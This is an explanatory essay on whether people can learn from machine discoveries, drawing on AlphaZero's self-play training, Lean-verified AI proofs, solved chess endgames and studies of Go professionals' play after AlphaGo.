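# Whether people can learn what machines discover: evidence from chess, Go and mathematics

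## What it would mean to learn from a machine's discovery

Computer programs now play chess and Go better than any person, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some of their discoveries surprise experts. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players alive, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play* that commentators thought some of its moves beautiful and creative. Move 37 of the second game became famous. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1939. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the result had passed verification by the next morning. By November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of computer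 code.

A "machine insight" is any correct and unexpected move, strategy or proof that a program produces, whether or not anyone can explain it. People who encounter one usually want more than the result. A Go professional wants to know whether she can use anything from the strange move in her own games, and a mathematician wants to know why the theorem is true. Whether they can learn these things depends a good deal on what counts as learning.

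### Five things a person can do with a result

Suppose a coach shows a pupil a chess sacrifice called the Greek gift. White gives up a bishop for the pawn beside Black's castled king, the king comes out to capture the bishop, and White's knight and queen attack the king. The pupil can accept on trust that this wins, because the coach or a chess program has told her so. She can check it by working through Black's replies and confirming that each one loses. She can imitate it by playing the sacrifice whenever the same position comes up. She can transfer it, which means judging correctly whether the sacrifice works in a position nobody has shown her. And she can explain it to another pupil well enough that he can judge for himself.

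Copying and transfer can be told apart only when the position differs from the one in the lesson. If a black knight stands on f6, it guards both the pawn and the square White's queen needs, so the sacrifice usually just loses a bishop. A pupil who has only copied the lesson plays it anyway. A teacher who tests pupils only on positions from the lesson won't discover this, so any experiment on whether people have learned from a machine has to include cases the machine did not show them. Philosophers draw finer distinctions, but "understanding" here means a good enough grasp of why something holds to explain it and to handle new cases.

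The five do not always come in order. Many players imitate a strong program's openings without having checked them, and a player may transfer a pattern reliably for years without being able to put it into words. Some grounds for trust are also better than others. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that bad writing used to be a sign of a bad mathematician, and that AI "has broken that signal". A fluent argument from a language model is therefore weak grounds for believing the theorem, which is one reason mathematicians have turned to mechanical checking.

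### How game programs find moves

For most of their history, game programs combined what Plaat describes as a search function and an evaluation function. The search function looks ahead, as players do in their heads, and the evaluation function scores each position the search reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second. It also drew on a huge library of chess knowledge that its programmers had built in (Strogatz 2022, *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*). Its search could still find a move that astonished its programmers. But the knowledge behind the scores, such as what a rook is worth or how much an exposed king weakens a position, came from people, and anyone with access to the program could look it up.

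AlphaGo, by contrast, used "policy networks" to select moves and "value networks" to evaluate positions (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). A neural network uses a very long list of adjustable numbers to turn an input, here a board position, into an output by repeated arithmetic. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps until the outputs are good. AlphaGo's networks learned partly from records of games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaZero, had no human games to learn from. It was given the rules and improved by playing against itself, a method called self-play (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

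The procedure is worth following step by step, because most of the game cases depend on it. At the start the network's numbers are random, and so is the play. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that supplies the move probabilities is the policy network: it proposes likely good moves at a glance, before any looking ahead. Tree search then examines continuations move by move, and gives most of its effort to moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good forecasts so far, and that it has not yet visited often. The visit counts yield a second, better-informed set of probabilities, *π*. The program chooses moves from these for both sides until the game ends with an actual result, *z*. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, *θ*, to make this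 quantity small:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² is large when the network's forecast *v* was far from the game's result *z*. The term −*π* · log *p* is large when the network's initial move probabilities *p* differed greatly from the probabilities *π* produced by the search. The last term, scaled by a constant *c*, keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The next games use the adjusted network. Its better guesses improve the search, and the improved search gives the network better targets to match. Over many thousands of rounds, the network learns to propose, without searching, moves that once took a search to find.

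In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of their 100 games. It searched 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", which is fair, although 80 thousand positions a second is still far more than a human can search. They also report that AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve most common human openings, so self-play produces chess that people can recognise. But this overlap is limited evidence that people could learn the rest of what AlphaZero discovered, because it consists of moves people already knew, and two players can choose the same move for different reasons.

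What AlphaZero learned is stored as numbers in its network, and nobody wrote it down. Nesterov (2026) writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that no human can look at the matrices of a chess network and say what insight it uses to beat people. That is true of direct inspection, but whether researchers can extract the knowledge with cleverer methods is an empirical question, and some have tried to do so.

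### What a proof checker certifies

A mathematical result can come with its own justification, a proof, which results in games mostly lack. Nesterov gives a definition of proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". For example, "12 is even" follows from "12 is divisible by 4" and "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even". A computer can check this step by comparing the forms of the three sentences, without knowing what "even" means.

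A formal proof is one that a person or program has written in a language exact enough for a machine to check every step. Mathematicians rarely write this way because the proofs become extremely long. Most recent formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft. *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes Lean's two layers. A large outer layer translates what the author wrote into a minimal logical language, and a small inner program, the kernel, checks the translation step by step. The article compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's books balance without knowing anything about its business.

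Using one computer program to check another's work is somewhat circular, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two answers. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a fault in one is unlikely to recur in the others. The checker also applies fixed rules literally, whereas an AI model works by statistical guesswork, so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. A reader can also ask Lean which axioms a proof relies on. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the list should contain at most three standard axioms, and any step the author skipped will also appear in it.

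The kernel cannot determine whether the theorem it has checked is the one people had in mind, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes explicit. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote two lines of Lean that look like this theorem but state something false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. A person therefore has to read the statement, even when no one could read the proof. Xataka lists the four questions Buzzard sets out for any claim of this sort: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether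 it exploits some flaw in Lean. For the Riemann hypothesis, the answers were favourable within a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) left the explanation of the proof's new ideas to later work.

All four questions can have good answers while nobody knows why the theorem is true. This gap between checking and understanding existed before AI wrote any of the proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, challenged Lean's users to check a theorem he was not entirely sure of. Johan Commelin led the team that did it. According to Lean (2026), the project behind the language, the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

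Opinions differ on what a person gains from receiving a certificate. Friedman (2026), in *Human skepticism and formal verification*, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority, since he has not convinced himself of them. Nuccio (2026), in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding*, argues that mathematicians who formalise a piece of mathematics come to understand it better, and that this understanding is the content of what they produce. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Nuccio is writing about people who do the formalising and Friedman about people who receive the result. When an AI system has written the formal proof, everyone starts in Friedman's position. In terms of the five levels, a person who relies on the kernel has accepted the result on trust, though on about the best grounds for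 trust that anyone has devised.

### Ideas and searches

Some of a machine's discoveries rest on an idea that a person could apply to other problems, while others rest on a very large search and may offer little that can be used elsewhere. A chess move, for example, can be strong because of a principle that holds in many similar positions, or because one line of play, twenty moves deep, happens to work out.

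Mathematics has clear examples of the second sort. Mathematicians showed in 1976 that four colours suffice for any map by breaking the problem into thousands of small cases and writing programs to verify each one. Tao thinks a conceptually clear proof is still missing, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese summary of interviews. The mathematician Timothy Chow gives the plainest example, "Checkers is a draw," in *"Mere" correctness of a proof*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. The theorem is four words long, but there may be no shorter explanation of why it is true than the play itself.

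A proof's length can mislead as a guide to how much it explains. In the same exchange another contributor, Joe Shipman, suggested that any short proof explains more than any much longer one, and Chow (2018) replied that it was more important to stay close to what people ordinarily mean by "explanatory". The examples support Chow's view. William McCune's computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, fills only half a page, yet Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, describes its substitutions as so strange that no human had found them in 60 years. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 129 pages, but it is full of ideas that number theorists went on to use. When Anthropic's AI system Claude turned a proof of the theorem into Lean, the code ran to 13 million lines, as TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using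 Claude* reports, but that count mostly reflects how much a machine needs to have spelled out.

A better test is whether people who have studied a machine's discovery do better on the next problem without the machine. If they do, the discovery contained an idea, but a lack of improvement doesn't show that it had none, because they may have missed it. Chow concedes that it could be practically impossible to show that a theorem has no explanatory proof.

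### What "could not learn" can mean

The claim that nobody could learn what a machine has found can mean any of three things, and people who make it do not always notice which they mean. The first is that nobody could learn it in the time available. Prospect's *The future of proof* equates a three-gigabyte computer file with about 10,000 full-length novels, which would take 27 years to read at one a day. A chess player with two minutes left on the clock also lacks time, but in the months after the game she may master the idea that beat her.

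People who say that humans can't learn what a machine has discovered may mean that nobody could do so without tools or years of preparation. Plaat notes that it takes years of training to play Go well, so a beginner can't yet understand most of what a professional knows. Friedman recalls describing a research problem to a famous mathematician, who identified in one conversation certain hypotheses that it would need. Friedman and his adviser had taken several months to reach the same conclusion. Friedman attributes the difference to intuition the mathematician had built up over many years.

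Or they may mean that the human mind is by its nature unable to do it, even with unlimited time and help, much as a dog presumably cannot grasp prime numbers. Philosophers call this "cognitive closure". It is by far the strongest of the three claims, and failing to follow a proof in an afternoon is almost no evidence for it.

Some failures fit none of these. In interviews summarised by Head Topics, the mathematician Daniel Litt distinguishes proofs too complex to read in a lifetime from proofs that somebody has explained badly. A better explanation would fix the second problem. When nobody is said to understand a proof, it also matters whether that means no single person or no group. Buzzard told Live Science that there are papers with 20 authors where each understands their own part and no one understands the whole, and this doesn't trouble him. De Moura expects that researchers could divide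 up a long machine proof in a similar way and come to understand it a piece at a time.

The cases, from solved chess endgames to the Riemann hypothesis, differ on all these points. For each, the evidence has to show how far people got with the machine's result and whether the result contained an idea to learn. Where people stopped short, it also matters whether more time, training or a better explanation would have been enough.

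## Solved chess endgames: perfect moves without reasons

Computers have solved chess for positions with few pieces. The solutions are stored in tablebases, which list every legal arrangement of the pieces with the result of best play and usually the number of moves needed to win. Nobody disputes these answers, so if people fail to learn from a tablebase, errors in the machine's play can't be the reason. Some of the world's strongest players failed to learn one ending from a tablebase, although a 14-year-old worked out the same ending overnight.

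### Working backwards from checkmate

In 1965, Richard Bellman proposed that a computer could solve endgames by starting from positions where the game is over and working back, rather than looking ahead from the position on the board. Ken Thompson, the Bell Laboratories programmer behind Unix, applied this method in the late 1970s to the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Frederic Friedel retells Thompson's explanation of the steps in ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*.

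The program first generates all 1.9 million legal positions with these four pieces. It marks as 0 those in which White, who has the queen, has checkmated Black. It takes back one White move from each of these and marks the resulting positions as 1, since White can mate from them in one move. It then marks as 2 the positions where Black is to move and every legal move leads to a marked position, since White can mate on the next move whatever Black does. The program repeats the last two steps with increasing numbers until it finds nothing new to mark.

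An ending with only a queen makes this easier to follow. Players name squares by column, a to h, and row, 1 to 8. Put Black's king on c8, White's king on c6 and White's queen on h7, with Black to move. The black king can go only to b8 or d8. If it goes to b8, the queen mates on b7, and if it goes to d8, the queen mates on d7. Both of those positions have the mark 1, so this one gets a 2. If White's king had come from c5, the position before that move gets a 3. In general, let *D*(*p*) be the mark of a position *p*, and let *q* stand for any position one move later:

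*D*(*p*) = 1 + the smallest *D*(*q*), if White is to move

*D*(*p*) = 1 + the largest *D*(*q*), if Black is to move and every *q* has a mark

White picks the smallest number to win quickly, and Black picks the largest to delay the loss. White cannot force a win from any position left unmarked.

Thompson's mainframe took half a day to work through queen against rook, and marked more than 90% of the positions. Some tables give the number of moves to mate, and others the number to "conversion", the point at which a capture or a pawn's promotion produces a simpler ending that the computer has already solved. In queen against rook, White needs at most 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, and at most 35 to give mate. Each further piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, about 424 trillion positions, and work on eight was still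 under way in 2026.

A program with a tablebase can always find a best move. It looks up the positions that its legal moves lead to and picks the move that leads to the best number. The computer needed no concept such as a trapped king or a badly placed rook to build the tablebase. It worked out each number from other numbers, starting from checkmate. A tablebase has a separate entry for each position, whereas AlphaZero's network has to evaluate positions it was not trained on, so it has to learn patterns of some kind. Friedel gives an example with six pieces in which White can win only by playing the rook to h7. That move leads to mate in 254 moves, and every other move allows a draw. The only explanation available from the tablebase is the list of those 254 moves.

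A player therefore has strong grounds to trust a tablebase. Programmers run a second program over the finished table to confirm that each entry is consistent with the entries for positions one move away. A player can copy the table's moves in any position she has memorised, but to win from other positions she needs reasons for choosing a move, which the table doesn't contain.

### Queen against rook

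Chess writers had known since the eighteenth century that the queen beats the rook, and most grandmasters considered the win trivial. In 1978 Walter Browne, who won the US Championship six times, played the queen's side against Belle, Thompson's chess machine. Belle used the tablebase to defend. They started from one of the hardest positions, a win in 31 moves with perfect play. Either player may claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win. After 45 moves he realised he would not win before the limit.

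He then studied the ending and played the machine again later that month from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the 50th move, the last one the rule allowed. Because the starting position had changed, he can't simply have memorised a winning sequence. He had transferred what he learned to a new position, though only barely and in a single game.

After a tournament round, Friedel also asked Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, the two world champions of the 1980s, to win with the queen against his computer. They could not, and laughed at the machine's defence. At another event, a young man bet a dollar on the challenge and fetched Artur Yusupov, one of the best players in the world, to play for him. Yusupov failed too. Peter Leko, then 14 and staying at Friedel's house, also failed at first, but he worked out the winning strategy in his head while lying in bed in the dark.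 He announced this at breakfast and proved it by playing faultlessly against the computer.

These are anecdotes about hurried attempts, and ChessBase gives no record of the games. They still make it unlikely that the ending was beyond human learning, since Leko needed only one night. The champions failed because they had learned to beat the defence that people put up, and the computer defended differently. Its best moves often took the rook far from its own king, to a square where the queen could not attack both at once, and few people had ever had to face that. In 1983 Kasparov won with queen against rook in about ten moves against Viktor Korchnoi, a great player who nevertheless did not defend like a tablebase. The grandmaster David Smerdon observes that the queen usually wins when both players know the ending equally well, but that winning becomes extraordinarily difficult against someone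 who knows the best defence.

### Nunn's rules

The English grandmaster John Nunn worked through the tablebases for several kinds of ending and wrote three books on what he found. He divides the win with queen against rook into phases. White brings up his king and forces Black's king towards the edge of the board. Black can then use his rook as a barrier on the fourth row from that edge. When White breaks this barrier, Black can set up another on the third row, and finally one on the second. White aims for a position that the French master François-André Philidor published in 1777.

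In Philidor's position, Black has his king on b8 and his rook on b7, and White has his king on c6 and his queen on a5. If it is Black's turn, he loses because he has to move. A king move loses the rook at once. If the rook moves away, White's queen gives a series of checks that ends in a fork, a simultaneous attack on king and rook. For instance, if the rook goes to b2, the queen moves to e5 and attacks both along diagonals. If it is White's turn, he needs to reach the same position with Black to move. His queen checks on e5 and then a1 before returning to a5. This takes the queen three moves, while Black's king makes two and ends up back on b8, so it is now Black's turn.

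A tablebase contains each of these moves, but a reader could study them for a long time without noticing that White was losing a turn on purpose. The idea works against every rook move and is easy to remember once someone has pointed it out.

The third-row barrier is the hardest part. Nunn thinks a strong player can probably work out at the board how to break down the second-row defence, but must know in advance how to break the third. His key move takes the queen away from a square that seems to dominate the board. The rook then has no safe square left on its row, so Black's king has to move, and the queen can cross to the other side with check. Every winning method in this position involves an odd-looking move like this. But Nunn says White needs to know only two positions, out of 1.9 million, which differ in where the rook stands. Edward Freeborough's 1895 book on the ending ran to 130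 pages.

Nunn's rules also deliberately depart from the tablebase, because a slightly slower win that follows a plan is often easier for a person than the fastest one. When the Icelandic grandmaster Hannes Stefánsson beat Karsten Müller, who co-wrote an endgame manual, with the queen, Nunn found that two of Stefánsson's moves each delayed the win by three or four moves, but still described his play as precise and logical. A teacher who graded pupils by their agreement with the tablebase would mark them down for the moves that made the win manageable.

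Not everyone learned the rules after they were published. In a 2006 game between Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko, the player with the queen took some forty moves to break down the fourth-row defence. He then gave a natural but useless check and made a king move that let the defender force stalemate by sacrificing the rook. Smerdon thinks the ending is taught too little given how often it occurs. Failures like this are better evidence of what players study than of what they could learn.

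### Bishop and knight against a bare king

The mate with bishop and knight is a good endgame for teaching because it is difficult and finite, and has a plan that a beginner can state. With perfect play it takes at most 33 moves, which leaves 17 to spare under the fifty-move rule. A player who moves without a plan can easily use up those 17.

The plan follows from the bishop staying on squares of one colour for the whole game. Suppose it moves on light squares and Black's king is in a light corner, a8. White puts his king on b6, where it guards a7 and b7, and his knight on a6, where it guards b8. The black king then has no escape, and the bishop gives mate from anywhere on the long diagonal. The bishop cannot attack a king in a dark corner, so the knight would have to give the final check there. Such mates exist, but Black can avoid them. So White first uses all his pieces to drive the king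 from the centre to an edge, where a good defender heads for a dark corner. He then drives it along the edge to a light corner and mates there.

A tablebase gives each position a number that falls by one with each move of best play, but these numbers don't show where one stage of the ending stops and the next begins. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) proposed a method that uses the numbers to split the ending automatically into stages with different objectives. It derives a separate evaluation function for each stage, which a program can use in its search while that stage lasts. The function for an early stage might reward White for keeping the enemy king near the edge, while a later one might reward progress towards the right corner. Sadikov and Bratko wanted the resulting games to resemble those of a human expert, who reaches each goal reliably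 and does not mind taking longer than necessary.

*Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (Guid, Možina and colleagues, 2010) puts strategies for the bishop and knight endgame into a form meant for students. The approach is attractive because the tablebase can also be used to test them. It provides a perfect defender for any new starting position and an exact count of the moves a student wastes.

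But success with this ending is limited evidence that people can learn what only a machine has found, because players knew the three stages long before tablebases existed. The work can show that a plan people would recognise can be recovered from a table that contains no plans. That would matter a great deal if the same method worked on an ending nobody understands.

### Wins that take hundreds of moves

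In 1983 Thompson's tablebase for two bishops against a knight overturned a verdict dating from 1851, when Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that the knight's side could draw with a fortress, a compact set-up that the attacker can't break into. The bishops generally win, although it can take up to 66 moves to capture the knight and 78 to mate. People could explain and teach the fortress idea, but it was wrong. The international chess federation, FIDE, responded to such discoveries in 1988 by allowing 75 moves in this ending and five others. In 1992 it went back to 50, so a player who mastered the longest of these wins could no longer use them in a tournament.

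Wins with six pieces are much longer. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with rook and knight against two knights in which White needs 243 moves to reach conversion. Thompson and Peter Karrer later calculated that mate takes 262. *Rook handling* (2005), a page of an online chess diary, reports that Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval broke the record in October 2005 with a seven-piece win of 290 moves, in which two rooks and a knight beat two rooks. Bourzutschky expected longer wins, and within a year the two had found a position that takes 517 moves to conversion. The longest mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves and was found in 2012, when the full tables were nearly finished. The longest known win with eight pieces, which Bourzutschky found in 2021, takes 584 moves to conversion. Researchers had expected a mate in about 1,000 moves, but they have searched only part of the eight-piece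 endings.

The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's wins and thought that a grandmaster would understand them no better than someone who had learned the game yesterday. He compared playing through them to having the meaning of life revealed in Estonian. Kasparov similarly told Friedel, "we know that humans cannot solve these kinds of endings."

Friedel then tried an easier question on Kasparov, who was at a training camp with four of the best analysts in the world, preparing for a championship match. Friedel showed them two positions from the middle of a six-piece win of about 200 moves, explained that White needs eight exact moves to get from one to the other, and asked only which position came first. After a few minutes the whole team laughed and said it was impossible to tell, because both positions looked equivalent.

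This result is more informative than another failure to win, because a player can misplay an ending he broadly understands. Someone who can't tell whether White is nearer to winning after eight perfect moves doesn't know what progress looks like in that ending, and a plan consists mostly of steps the player recognizes as progress. However, Friedel allowed only a few minutes and used only one pair of positions, and eight moves out of 200 is a small step. Nobody seems to have asked the same question about positions a hundred moves apart, or asked it of people who had spent a month studying the ending.

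### No idea to find, or none found yet

The longest wins may involve only calculation and no compact idea, or they may contain ideas that nobody has found yet, as queen against rook once did.

For people to use a compact rule, it must also be quick to apply for someone with a human memory and a few minutes on the clock. The program that builds a tablebase is short: it generates the positions, marks the mates and works backwards. In one sense, its few lines of code summarise every win in the table, including all 549 moves of the longest mate. But players can't use them as an explanation, because running them took Thompson's mainframe half a day for just four pieces. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, made limits of this kind central to his work on chess. The first explanation is therefore that no rule for these endings is both short and quick to apply, which nobody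 has proved.

Nunn's two positions show that the computer's play with queen against rook has a logic people can follow, even though Browne, Karpov, Kasparov and Yusupov all lost their way in that endgame. This is a reason not to read too much into early failures. Composers of chess puzzles have also found reasons for single moves. In a study that Harold van der Heijden published in 2001, White draws only by moving his king to b4, and the obvious alternative, b5, loses. The reason is that three moves later a position can arise in which whoever has to move is worse off for it, and White must make sure that it is Black's turn. The trainer Mark Dvoretsky was sure that van der Heijden had found the position with Thompson's database, and admired the study anyway. Specialists also find puzzles in these tables that rest on complex computer analysis without a sharp idea behind them. Dvoretsky was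 less keen on those, and thought they would interest only certain aesthetes.

For the longest wins, the evidence leans towards the first explanation. Kasparov's team could find no sign of progress, and chess programs without a tablebase cannot find mates of more than 500 moves during a game, so the general patterns in their evaluation functions are evidently not enough. Parts of these wins may still make sense. Krabbé pointed out that the moves he had played through aimed at conversion, an intermediate goal, which made them at least vaguely resemble ordinary chess.

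Hardly anyone has looked for reasons in these endings, which supports the second explanation. Krabbé noted that Stiller's endings had never occurred in a real game and probably never would, and the fifty-move rule would make them draws if they did. Queen against rook does occur, so players had a reason to study it and Nunn had readers to write for. Understanding rook and knight against two knights wouldn't help anyone win a game, so the lack of an explanation after a few decades is weaker evidence that it can't be explained than it would be for an ending players cared about.

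## Go after AlphaGo: what professional players learned

Professional Go players have had a stronger reason to study machine play than anyone has had to study a 549-move chess ending, because they play for prize money and the programs' moves can win games. Archives record how they played before and after the programs overtook them.

Two players take turns to place black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to its connected group. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is easiest to enclose in a corner and hardest in the centre, so games begin in the corners. Players count lines inwards from the edge, because a stone's use depends largely on its distance from the edge.

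### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in its second game against Lee Sedol. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth, a move called a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit presses the opponent towards the edge, so he gains territory along the side while the attacker gains a wall facing the centre. Players had long thought this a fair exchange when the opponent's stone was on the third line, because he gained only a narrow strip. Teachers had told generations of pupils that the wider strip gained from the fourth line was too much to give away.

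Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. One English-language commentator thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost all five games of a private match to AlphaGo the previous October. He said he had never seen a person play such a move, and then called it beautiful.

People often repeat that the move had a one in ten thousand chance. The figure comes from David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind and looked up the program's calculation after the game. In the version of AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues published, the policy network that guided the search had learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an internet server. Its output estimated how often such players would choose the move, not how good the move was.

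A network that rated the move so low would never have played it alone. The search gave it a chance. At each step the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average forecast from the continuations tried so far, on a scale from −1 to +1, and *P*(*a*) is the policy network's probability. *N* counts the search's visits to the position, *n*(*a*) counts how many of them tried *a*, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* = 5 and the search has never tried a move with *P* = 0.0001. The move's bonus is 0.05 after 10,000 visits and 0.5 after a million, and eventually it is large enough for the search to try the move. From then on *Q* matters more. If the continuations go well, the search keeps returning to the move, and AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. AlphaGo played move 37 because its evaluation of the positions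 that followed outweighed the prediction that almost no human would play it.

After the game, professionals explained that the stone worked together with Black's positions elsewhere and that its influence over the centre was worth more than the strip of territory White received. Players ordinarily give reasons of this kind, and others could use this one. But the professionals gave it after they knew that AlphaGo had won, and they had no way to compare it with anything in the program. Professionals did begin to play fifth-line shoulder hits in their own games. If they chose suitable positions for them, that was transfer, though a single type of move is limited evidence.

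Fan Hui, who went on to advise the AlphaGo team, told Quartz in *The game is amazing. Crazy. Beautiful* that AlphaGo was a partner in understanding Go, and that after 4,000 years people understood maybe 5% of the game. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, writes in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that he was delighted that human play had improved because of the creative moves of superhuman programs. He cites an analysis of 71 years of professional games, which supports part of his claim.

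### Seventy-one years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each one with KataGo, a free program by David Wu that is far stronger than any person. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The score for the human move was

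100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision, 58 billion in all. Scores stayed nearly flat for 66 years, which surprised the researchers, and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

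A game's novelty index is 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the archive. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scores 50. The index tends to fall as an archive grows, because more sequences have already been played. After 2016 it jumped instead, so players were reaching new sequences earlier in the game.

To connect the two measures, Shin and colleagues compared the first new move of each game with all other moves. Before the programs arrived, a new move scored about 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, other things being equal. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points. This fits the idea that professionals learned from AlphaGo which new moves were worth trying.

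Nearly all the improvement came from moves that the analysis treats as ordinary, which include copied moves and everything players worked out for themselves after the first new move in a game. The method counts only one new move per game, out of as many as 60, and an extra half point on one move in 60 raises the average by less than a hundredth of a point. Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused better play or merely accompanied it.

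*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a second group's study (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), found the same improvement using a different free program, Leela Zero. It evaluated 749,190 moves from 24,973 games played between 2015 and 2019. That is exactly 30 moves per game, so the main result covers only the opening. Before February 2017, when the first free program of superhuman strength appeared, each professional move lowered the player's winning chances by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%, and eventually by nearly half. Players also chose the program's top-ranked move more often. Tournament rules forbid any help during play, so the players were relying on their own knowledge and judgement.

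Players under about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. Professionals at every skill level improved, the weakest slightly more than the strongest. To see whether access mattered, Choi and colleagues compared China and South Korea with Japan, where the public had shown much less interest in AlphaGo and professionals adopted the programs more slowly. The Chinese and Korean players improved significantly more. Crazy Stone, a program of amateur strength, had produced no improvement in 2015, so having a program always available to practice against was evidently not enough. None of these comparisons includes a group of professionals known never to have used the software, and nobody recorded who used it or for how long.

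### A program that players could question

The public could not run AlphaGo, so players had only the records of its games and had to guess the purpose of each move. Leela Zero, which appeared in October 2017, could run on their own computers. It showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used the time between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release to examine whether seeing more than the moves helped players.

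A study of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 found that the players' moves barely improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory but improved markedly after Leela Zero's release. South Korea requires men to serve 18 to 24 months in the armed forces, and conscripts were a natural comparison group because they had little or no access to the programs. Players who kept their access improved in the months after the release. The conscripts' monthly results did not change significantly, except in April 2018.

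Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning rather than from its actions, but the timing supports only a weaker conclusion. Leela Zero also let players analyse any position, including ones they had just misplayed, whereas AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves in the positions that happened to arise. Players also needed time to absorb AlphaGo's style, so some of the later gain may have been a delayed effect. The conscripts lacked the software, but they also had little time to train and could enter at most about one tournament a month.

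The programs give players a list of moves with percentages, which hardly counts as reasoning. A player can see that one move wins 6% more often than another and what would probably happen next, but he has to work out the reason himself. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who has been the world's best player for most of the 2020s, said that players used to replay a game together and argue about where it had gone wrong. Those discussions became almost meaningless, he said, once a program could show how much each move had reduced a player's chance of winning. He said the programs had helped him enormously, but players had put their reasons into words in the discussions he gave up.

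Newer systems may restore some of this. According to *AI Finds A Way*, models can now justify their moves in English. Researchers have analysed no game records from after 2021, so their studies cannot show whether such explanations help professionals.

### Did they memorise it?

Go players memorise established corner sequences, called joseki. Professionals could therefore have improved just by replacing their old joseki with the programs', without understanding Go any better.

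Shin and colleagues tested whether players were only copying programs. They removed every human move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still improved. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before by move 21. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the archive, as if they had been played before the human games, so that a move copied from a program would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

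A competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these tests suit chess better than Go. In Go, a position can be new as a whole while each corner follows a sequence that both players know. In one of his own practice games, the position stopped matching any game in the archive at move 7, yet at move 36 both players had still made only moves he had memorised in their local settings. An opponent who doesn't play the program's top-ranked move often plays its second or third, which is equally familiar. He estimates that he makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60.

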